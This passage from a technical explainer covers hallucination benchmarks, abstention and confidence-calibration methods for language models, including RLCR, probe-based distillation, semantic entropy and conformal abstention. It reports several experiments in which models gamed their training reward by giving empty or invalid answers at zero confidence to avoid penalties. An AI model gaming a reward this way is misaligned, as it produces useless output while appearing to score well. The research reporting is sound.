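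| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Abstaining every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 0 |

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the test might use a penalty of 0.5. At that penalty the two models would be nearly tied. At a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, answering no questions would score far better than Fable's answers. The table's figures hold only if the models would behave the same way under every penalty. A model told that it loses 9 points for each error might abstain more, as the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did.

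Suppose a researcher spends five minutes looking up each question that the model leaves unanswered. Carbon leaves about 27 more of these per hundred than Fable, which adds two and a quarter hours of work, but it also gives 17 fewer wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice if each wrong answer would do more harm than losing about eight minutes, and a false citation in a court filing would do much more. Fable suits work in which errors are quick to spot, such as suggesting a half-remembered name that the user will recognise, or a function name that the user can check by running the code. Carbon suits software that acts on answers without a person reading them first.

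These figures do not show which model knows more. Fable may have more facts stored, or Carbon may have declined questions it would have answered correctly. The Fable results also come from more than one model, because the tested system includes a fallback. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place.

If the 3,000 questions are treated as a random sample, Fable's net score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The eight-point gap between Fable and Carbon is well outside that range, but the two-point gap between Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 is not.

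### What the hallucination rate does and does not measure

Most of Fable's answers were correct, even though its hallucination rate was 69%, because the rate leaves out every question that the model got right. A model that answered 96 questions out of 100 correctly, got 3 wrong and declined to answer 1 would have a rate of 75%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 22 errors per hundred, had a rate of 26%. The Decoder's article on Gemini 3 Pro misstates the definition, describing the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which would always be 100% if taken literally.

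Artificial Analysis explains the rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, but the rate counts every error as a failure to abstain, even when answering was the right choice given what the model could tell beforehand. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions should answer them all. It will get about 90 right and 10 wrong, for a net score of about 80 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

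For the same reason, learning a fact can make the rate worse. If Fable learned the answer to one of the ten questions per hundred that it left unanswered, it would have 69 right answers and still 22 wrong ones, but its rate would rise from 69% to 71%.

This affects the company's main ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. In the example, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy and subtracts about 0.11 through the hallucination rate. Rounding makes it unclear which effect is larger, but a model like Fable would gain essentially nothing in the index for replacing "I don't know" with a right answer. Using the net score instead would avoid this.

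Even so, the index partly addresses the concern in the *Nature* study that special tests for hallucination achieve little while the main rankings reward guessing. It is a prominent ranking that gives some credit for abstaining, though it gives accuracy twice as much weight.

A model can also easily get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. None of those models came close to this, and even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the old version, at 1%. Its name suggests that it has only about a billion parameters, and Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally answer fewer questions correctly, so its low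 rate probably means that it rarely answered. Such a model seldom misleads anyone, but it also provides little information.

The net score handles this case better, because a model must give right answers to score above zero. The two measures are most informative alongside accuracy, because readers can then calculate how many answers were right, wrong and missing.

### When the model can search

Most leading chatbots can search the web, but AA-Omniscience forbids it. Outside the test, a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of abstaining, which makes Carbon's tendency to abstain more valuable. Suppose each model searches only on the questions it left unanswered in the test, finds the right answer 80% of the time and abstains otherwise. Carbon would then be right on about 88% of all questions and wrong on 5%. Fable would be right on 76% and wrong on 22%,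 because it would not search on the questions it had already answered wrongly. A developer could instead make the model search every time, which would cost more but depend less on the model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge.

Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that a small model like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit systems with search tools because it is good at declining questions it cannot answer. They also argue that models with search still need stored knowledge. In the launch announcement's example, a model asked about "MCP" may search for an invented "Multi Client Persistence" if it has not learned that the term means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

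Models can also improve by different amounts with and without search. Google DeepMind (2025) scores the two separately in its FACTS tests, and found that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's with search and 35% lower without it. On AA-Omniscience, both models had a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly, but it was no more likely to decline to answer when it lacked the correct answer.

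### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a known answer, so abstaining means only that the model doesn't know it. The test leaves out questions that nobody can answer directly. Some of these lack necessary information, such as "When will the train arrive if it left at noon?", which gives no distance or speed. Others rest on a false premise or concern something that nobody knows.

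Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of underspecified, outdated, subjective, false-premise and unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training for step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, and the decline appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most. A carefully written system prompt helped, but the researchers concluded that it did not fix the underlying weakness.

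A plausible reason is that the problems used in such training nearly always have an answer, so a model gets no reward for pointing out that a distance is missing but sometimes gets one for assuming a value.

The result is from 2025 and may not hold for all reasoning models. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had hallucination rates of 11% and 4% at a high reasoning setting, so a model can reason at length and still abstain often. But those two models were declining to answer questions about obscure facts. Noticing that a question is faulty is a different skill, and a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence of it.

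### The cost of abstaining too often

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. Its score was therefore at most 46, and by the same equation as before, it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 2% and no full answer to at least half.

For every hundred questions, Argon gave at least ten fewer right answers than Carbon and only two or three fewer wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is true of some medical and legal questions but few others.

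Argon may have less knowledge than Carbon, in which case it was right to abstain. AA-Omniscience cannot distinguish lack of knowledge from excessive caution because it does not record what a model would have answered had it been required to answer. Experiments that do record this show that caution can sacrifice correct answers. GPT-4o, for example, lost more right answers than wrong ones when Kumaran and colleagues gave it the option to abstain.

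Artificial Analysis could measure this by asking for a best guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did with I-CALM. A model whose guesses were right 10% of the time had good reason to abstain, but one whose guesses were right 60% of the time would have scored higher by answering, even with the benchmark's penalty for wrong answers.

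## Training a model to state its confidence with a scoring rule

A developer can train a model to give its best answer every time, along with the probability that the answer is right, instead of abstaining when it is unsure. A user who reads "15 June, 5%" then sees a guess that abstaining would have hidden, with a warning that it is probably wrong. A program can apply whatever confidence threshold suits its task.

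Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. The confidence numbers that models state still tend to be too high, so Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the number part of the reward in reinforcement learning. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

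### Why an accurate number earns the most

RLCR keeps the usual one point for a right answer but subtracts the Brier score, a penalty that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a single answer, it is the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *c*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Suppose that a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, its average reward is

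0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) − 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.36

If it states 0.95, the average reward falls to

0.6 × (1 − 0.05²) − 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.24

Understating also costs something, since a stated 0.3 earns 0.27. In general, if *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward simplifies to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores best on average by stating its actual chance of being right. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

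With the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.24, even if the model states exactly 0.6. The point for correctness removes this incentive to answer wrongly. When the stated confidence equals the probability *p* that the answer is right, the average reward is *p*², so the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and the 60% answer earns 0.36. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

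Damani and colleagues took a model that had already learned to answer questions and continued its training without the point for correctness, leaving the Brier score as the only reward. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, and its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

Some other proper scoring rules would leave the loophole open even if the model still got a point for a correct answer. The logarithmic score is one example. Its penalty grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer. With this score, an answer accurately stated at 60% confidence averages −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores zero. The deliberately wrong answer also scores better than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The researchers tried both rules in a small guessing game where the model had to predict a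 random draw from five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the one trained with the Brier score made real predictions and got 34% right. On ordinary reading questions, though, training with the logarithmic score did not cause this behavior.

The squared term also changes how much reward the model gains by becoming more accurate. Raising its chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under ordinary scoring, both improvements would add 0.1. RLCR therefore gives a smaller reward for improving on the hardest questions, although overall accuracy was hardly any lower in the experiments.

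RLCR gives no credit for abstaining, so the model still makes things up. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence. The winner was Annick Bricaud. A copy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning named a different wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also wrote that the society's website had no information on the winner, although it had no way to check the site. Both answers were wrong, but the RLCR model's low confidence gave the reader a reason to check its answer.

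### How much the training helped

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each answer in HotpotQA depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

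They compared the result with a copy trained only for correctness. They also tested that copy together with a classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the copy's answers were right. The table gives results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over six unfamiliar question sets.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | Unfamiliar sets, ECE | Unfamiliar sets, AUROC |
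|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary copy had an accuracy of 63% and an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

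The comparison with the ordinary copy somewhat favours RLCR, because that copy had not been trained to state a confidence. The researchers obtained its number by adding a sentence to the end of its output. The classifier is a stronger baseline. When they repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR and the classifier both lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and the classifier had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). However, RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence scores better separated correct from incorrect answers on unfamiliar questions.

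Prompting improved calibration much less than training did. Asking the ordinary copy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

Another experiment used a reward that gave one point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. The resulting model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.31. Such a reward teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, but gives it no reason to distinguish 60% from 90%.

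RLCR was less effective on one newer model, Qwen3-8B. That model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.23 with RLCR, compared with 0.38 and 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B.

### A similar reward that changed little

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained an already post-trained Qwen3-14B with a reward like RLCR's. During the longest run, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers describe these runs as lightly tuned and conclude only that calibration did not emerge easily in their setting.

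The Brier score itself is probably not the problem. ConfTuner (Yibo Li et al., 2025) applies a version of the score directly to the final confidence number, without reinforcement learning. When Xi and colleagues used ConfTuner on the same Qwen3-14B, the model's ECE on trivia questions fell from 0.178 to 0.048.

The difficulty may be that GRPO can only favour behaviour that already appears in some of the model's attempts. If the model states a confidence of about 0.9 in nearly every attempt at a question, there are few lower values to reward. Consistent with this, Damani and colleagues got weak discrimination (an AUROC of 0.53) when they took a model already trained to answer with ordinary reinforcement learning and trained only its analysis and confidence. But the method can still succeed from a post-trained model, as it did with their OLMo 2 model.

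### Teaching a model to state a probe's estimate

Xi and colleagues then took the confidence from the model's activations instead. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer would be right, using the activations after the reasoning and just before the answer. They tested it on four sets of factual questions with Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B. The probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence.

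A user who receives only text cannot run a probe, so the researchers used its estimates to create training examples, in a method they call probe-guided self-distillation:

1. The model answers each training question 20 times, with reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. The probe estimates the probability that each answer is right.
3. A program replaces the model's confidence numbers with the probe's estimate, both in the reasoning and after the answer.
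4. Another model rejects examples in which the wording no longer fits the new number.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, when the right answer is Glasgow, and stated a confidence of 85. The probe's estimate was 0.665, so the program changed both mentions of 85 to 66 and left the rest of the text unchanged. The wrong answer stays in the training data because the aim is to teach the model how much confidence to state, not to correct its answers.

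When the researchers fine-tuned the post-trained model they had used for reinforcement learning, its ECE on TriviaQA fell to 0.031. Their main version started from the pretrained Qwen3-14B and did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.024. On three other sets of factual questions, its average ECE was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. A control that skipped the third step had an ECE of 0.522 on those sets, so the improvement came from the new numbers, not the extra training.

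The model also learned more from the probe's estimates than from its own measured accuracy, the target that Lin, Hilton and Evans had used. Measured accuracy, the share of the 20 attempts that were right, was the better estimate of how often the model would answer a question correctly. Yet training on it gave an ECE of 0.227 on the three other sets. Most of the difference between the two targets came from questions that the trained models almost never answered correctly. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's estimate because it comes from the model's own activations. Measured accuracy also varies in ways that the activations do not reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation one question at a time.

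Rewriting the numbers throughout the response also kept them consistent with each other. ConfTuner trains only the final number, and when its reasoning also stated a confidence, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of answers, compared with 0.1% for the probe method. In a typical mismatch, the reasoning ended with "maybe around 60%" and the final number was 20.

The probe is better at recognising which questions the model can answer than which of its answers are right. On questions that Qwen3-14B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the probe's AUROC within a question was only 0.65. The probe also missed firm misconceptions, as does a model trained on its estimates. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question regardless of the options' order, the probe's average estimate was still 0.67.

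The method requires access to the activations only during training. A company could therefore use it to offer customers a stated confidence without releasing token probabilities.

### Words in place of numbers

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, but GPT-4o's phrases did not mean what people take them to mean. This would matter less if each model used its phrases consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" when its confidence was about 0.7, a developer could translate the word into that number.

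Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 question sets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it. They then gave each phrase a value equal to the average confidence of the sentences that contained it.

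These values differed from the model's confidence by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from another set, depending on the model. For GPT-5, the difference rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The phrases also had values similar to one another, although the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged from near 0 to near 1.

A reader could learn something from whether Qwen3-32B hedged, but little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly". When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, the model's rank correlation between question sets was 0.88, where 1 means that the phrases always came in the same order. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27. Most of the other models showed a drop too.

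A more elaborate prompt made the values of the phrases even more alike. The researchers told four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, a technique that had made hedges fit human meanings better in earlier work.

A developer can get around the problem by training the model to state numbers and converting them into words afterwards. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, do this in two stages. In the first, the model gives a confidence for every sentence, and most of the reward depends on how well these numbers match the agreement among its repeated answers. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will match. If *F* is the actual share and *G* the prediction, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

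*Z* = 1 − (*G* − *F*)²

which uses the same squared gap as the Brier score. When a response's confidence numbers match better than the average for that question, the training multiplies this part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose that two responses are both 0.2 above average and that 80% of their numbers match. A prediction of 90% raises the advantage to 0.398, while a prediction of 20% raises it to only 0.328. The model thus learns more from good responses whose quality it also judged correctly.

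In the second stage, another model rewrites the response with hedges that people associate with those numbers. A developer can change the hedging style without repeating the training. Liu and colleagues report that their feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning and that the method worked on ten tasks after training on one dataset. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also rewrite hedges to match a corrected confidence score, but they don't retrain the model that gave the answer.

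The first stage mainly rewards agreement with the model's own answers rather than correctness. A model that always gives the same false birthday would score well by stating it confidently. Liu and colleagues add smaller rewards for correctness and for calibration against the facts, which should limit this effect.

### Learning to abstain or checking afterwards

Some applications need only a decision to answer or abstain. A developer can train the model to make this decision, or leave the model unchanged and add a selector, a separate component that decides which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

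For the first approach, the researchers tried four versions of reinforcement learning with a reward for following the threshold. For the second, they generated 8,000 answers to training questions, labelled each as right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model to judge them. A simpler filter, like Moon's, used the original model's adjusted estimate of how likely each answer was to be true. The table shows results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over both thresholds. The score is the average reward per question, so always abstaining scores zero.

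| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and had a lower error rate. The differences among the versions of reinforcement learning were inconclusive because they changed direction when the researchers repeated training with different random seeds. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from only 504, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning is worse in general.

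Reinforcement learning may work poorly here partly because of how the reward is defined. A right answer earns one point more than a wrong one at both thresholds (0.35 against −0.65 at the lower, 0.15 against −0.85 at the higher). If the model answers on every attempt at a question, comparing those attempts gives the same result at either threshold, so the model learns nothing about when to be stricter. It learns this only when it abstains on some attempts and answers on others.

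The selector, trained only on TriviaQA, was less successful on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong, which scored slightly worse than always abstaining. The low score was partly due to automatic grading, which rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. After a person reviewed a sample of the answers, the corrected score was too close to zero to show whether the selector was better or worse than abstaining.

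### A stated number on a new kind of question

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions conceals large differences between the six sets:

| Question set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, RLCR | ECE, ordinary reinforcement learning | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
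| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The RLCR model was much too confident on SimpleQA and not confident enough on CommonsenseQA. Its average stated confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, assuming nearly all the error on each set runs in one direction. By that estimate, its confidence differed by only about 15 points between the two sets, while its accuracy differed by 79. The ordinary copy was well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it stated nearly 100% confidence for everything and most of its answers there were right.

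A change in difficulty can distort a number even when the model detects its errors as well as before. Suppose that a model learned to state its confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and that it now faces questions it gets right only 7% of the time. If its internal signs of a right or wrong answer are otherwise unchanged, then

true odds = stated odds × (0.07/0.93) ÷ (0.70/0.30)

A stated confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) would then mean odds of about 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 38%. A stated confidence of 70% would mean a probability of 7%.

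The model that learned from the probe faced almost exactly this change when it went from TriviaQA to SimpleQA. It did better than the calculation suggests, with an ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.661 for the original model. This implies an average stated confidence of about 19% on questions it got right about 8% of the time. It had evidently learned to recognise many of the questions it could not answer. Rescaling the original model's stated confidence to fit TriviaQA worked much less well, lowering the ECE to 0.013 on TriviaQA but leaving it at 0.274 on the three other sets.

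The probe itself made the opposite error on mathematics, where it was underconfident. On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B got 94% of the scored answers right. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones well (AUROC 0.864), but its ECE of 0.398 implies that its average estimate was only about 55%. Xi and colleagues therefore claim good calibration only for questions about facts.

A developer who wants to use stated confidence in a new field should first test it on questions from that field with known answers. On a hundred questions like those in SimpleQA, the developer would find that the RLCR model gets about 12% right, give or take six points, which is enough to show that its average confidence of 46% is far too high. The developer could then scale the confidence down, but the AUROC would stay at 0.60, so the model's few right answers would still be hard to tell from its wrong ones.

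## Semantic entropy and other estimates made by asking repeatedly

A developer who cannot retrain a model, or who distrusts its stated confidence, can ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The two-sample check in the *Nature* study of scoring is the simplest version. An earlier method, SelfCheckGPT (2023), flags a sentence as a likely hallucination when other samples from the same model contradict it (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026). Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures the disagreement among answers as a single number.

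### From ten answers to one number

The method has three steps:

1. A program sends the model the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
2. A second model compares the answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The program calculates each group's share of the answers and computes the entropy of the shares.

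If *p* is the share of a group, then

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose that six answers give one date, three give another and one gives a third. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

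The second step separates uncertainty about the fact from variation in the wording. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, phrased its answer to a question about the construction industry differently each time, but always named the industrial sector. The entropy of the exact wordings was high, while the semantic entropy was low. When asked what a protein called STARD10 does, the model described a different function in each sample, and both entropies were high.

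The program can wrongly separate answers that agree or group answers that differ. It once separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so reported uncertainty about a date on which the answers agreed. In another case, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

Ten samples can also miss an alternative answer. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, the chance that it never appears in ten samples is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With five samples, the chance is 59%. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the method, along with the all-or-nothing grouping of answers, which ignores partial similarity.

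The example counts answers, which is the "discrete" version of semantic entropy. The main version weights the groups by token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well, so the method still works with commercial models that no longer return those probabilities.

### The results in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. They used six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and asked for one-sentence answers. The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

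| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. But P(True) improved with model size, and the researchers expected it might become more competitive in more capable models.

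Semantic entropy is harder to estimate for longer answers because two biographies of the same person can mention different things without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, they generated six questions that the claim might answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and averaged the semantic entropy over the six. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it took 18 extra answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography.

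GPT-4 sometimes replied that the information was unavailable. Several such replies would agree with each other and get a low entropy, so the researchers assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown".

### Ten identical wrong answers

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten right answers. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

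Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent. They tested several signals on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The ranges cover all four models and both question sets.

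| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The figures for semantic entropy are low largely because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. That selection does not explain why P(True) and the probe also did worse. Repeated errors evidently resemble right answers in other ways too, as do the high-certainty errors that researchers found inside other models.

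Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. This can lower semantic entropy's AUROC as models improve. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 for varying errors and 0.45 for repeated ones. For a small model that makes 30 varying and 5 repeated errors per hundred questions, the weighted average over all errors is 0.84. For a larger model that makes 10 varying and 5 repeated errors, it is 0.75. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the method works on a current frontier model.

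A different model often does not make the same error. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. This figure excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time. At least for this pair, asking a second model is therefore more useful than asking the first one an eleventh time.

### Reasoning models

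Repeated sampling takes more compute with models that reason at length, and it may also add less information, because a single run can consider several answers and discard all but one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared two signals on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. One signal was agreement, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The other was the model's stated confidence, averaged over those samples. The paper also tested the plain average of the two signals.

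| Signal | Samples | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, science and related subjects | AUROC, humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

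Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Agreement alone needed several samples to match a single statement of confidence. For one of the models, agreement was also much less informative after long reasoning than after short reasoning, even with the same total token budget.

Law questions were an exception. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.574, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Averaging eight stated confidences raised it to 0.594, while agreement among eight samples reached 0.668.

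In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that use only a model's text. No method was best in every setting, but those that combined several signals did well in most.

### Using labelled questions to set a cut-off

An entropy of 0.90 does not tell a developer whether to release the answer. Conformal abstention sets the cut-off with a sample of questions whose right answers are known. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, scored an answer by how many of ten further samples matched it, and the system abstained if the score was too low. The developer chooses a tolerated error level α and labels *n* questions. The system then uses the lowest cut-off for which

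(wrong answers released + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. Suppose a developer labels 199 questions and sets α at 10%.

| Matches required | Answers released | Of these, wrong | (Wrong + 1)/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 79 | 40% |
| 5 | 140 | 34 | 17.5% |
| 7 | 110 | 19 | 10% |
| 9 | 80 | 10 | 5.5% |

The system would require seven matches. The probability that it answers a new question *and* gets it wrong is guaranteed to be at most α if the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Questions drawn at random from the same pool meet this condition.

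The guarantee limits the system's error rate over all questions, including those it declines to answer, so the error rate among the answers users see can exceed the target. In the example, 19 of the 110 released answers (17%) are wrong, although the system meets its 10% target.

It is also an average over all the labelled samples the developer might have drawn, so with any one sample the true rate may be above the target. For 1,000 labelled questions, a formula from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives a 95% chance that the true rate is at most about 3.8 points above the target.

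In experiments with Google's Gemini Pro, agreement was a much better score than token probabilities when answers were long. On a set of timetable puzzles, with a 10% target and the largest labelled sample, the system abstained on 11% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly when it used the agreement score. When it used the probability of the whole answer, it abstained on 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. The two scores performed about equally well on short trivia answers.

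#### A bound on the error rate among answers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among released answers is the more useful quantity, and they derive a bound for it. The developer chooses how often the system should answer, and the labelled questions show how many right answers survive the cut-off. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, Bayes' rule gives

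share right among released answers ≥ (share of right answers kept × share right before filtering) ÷ share of questions answered

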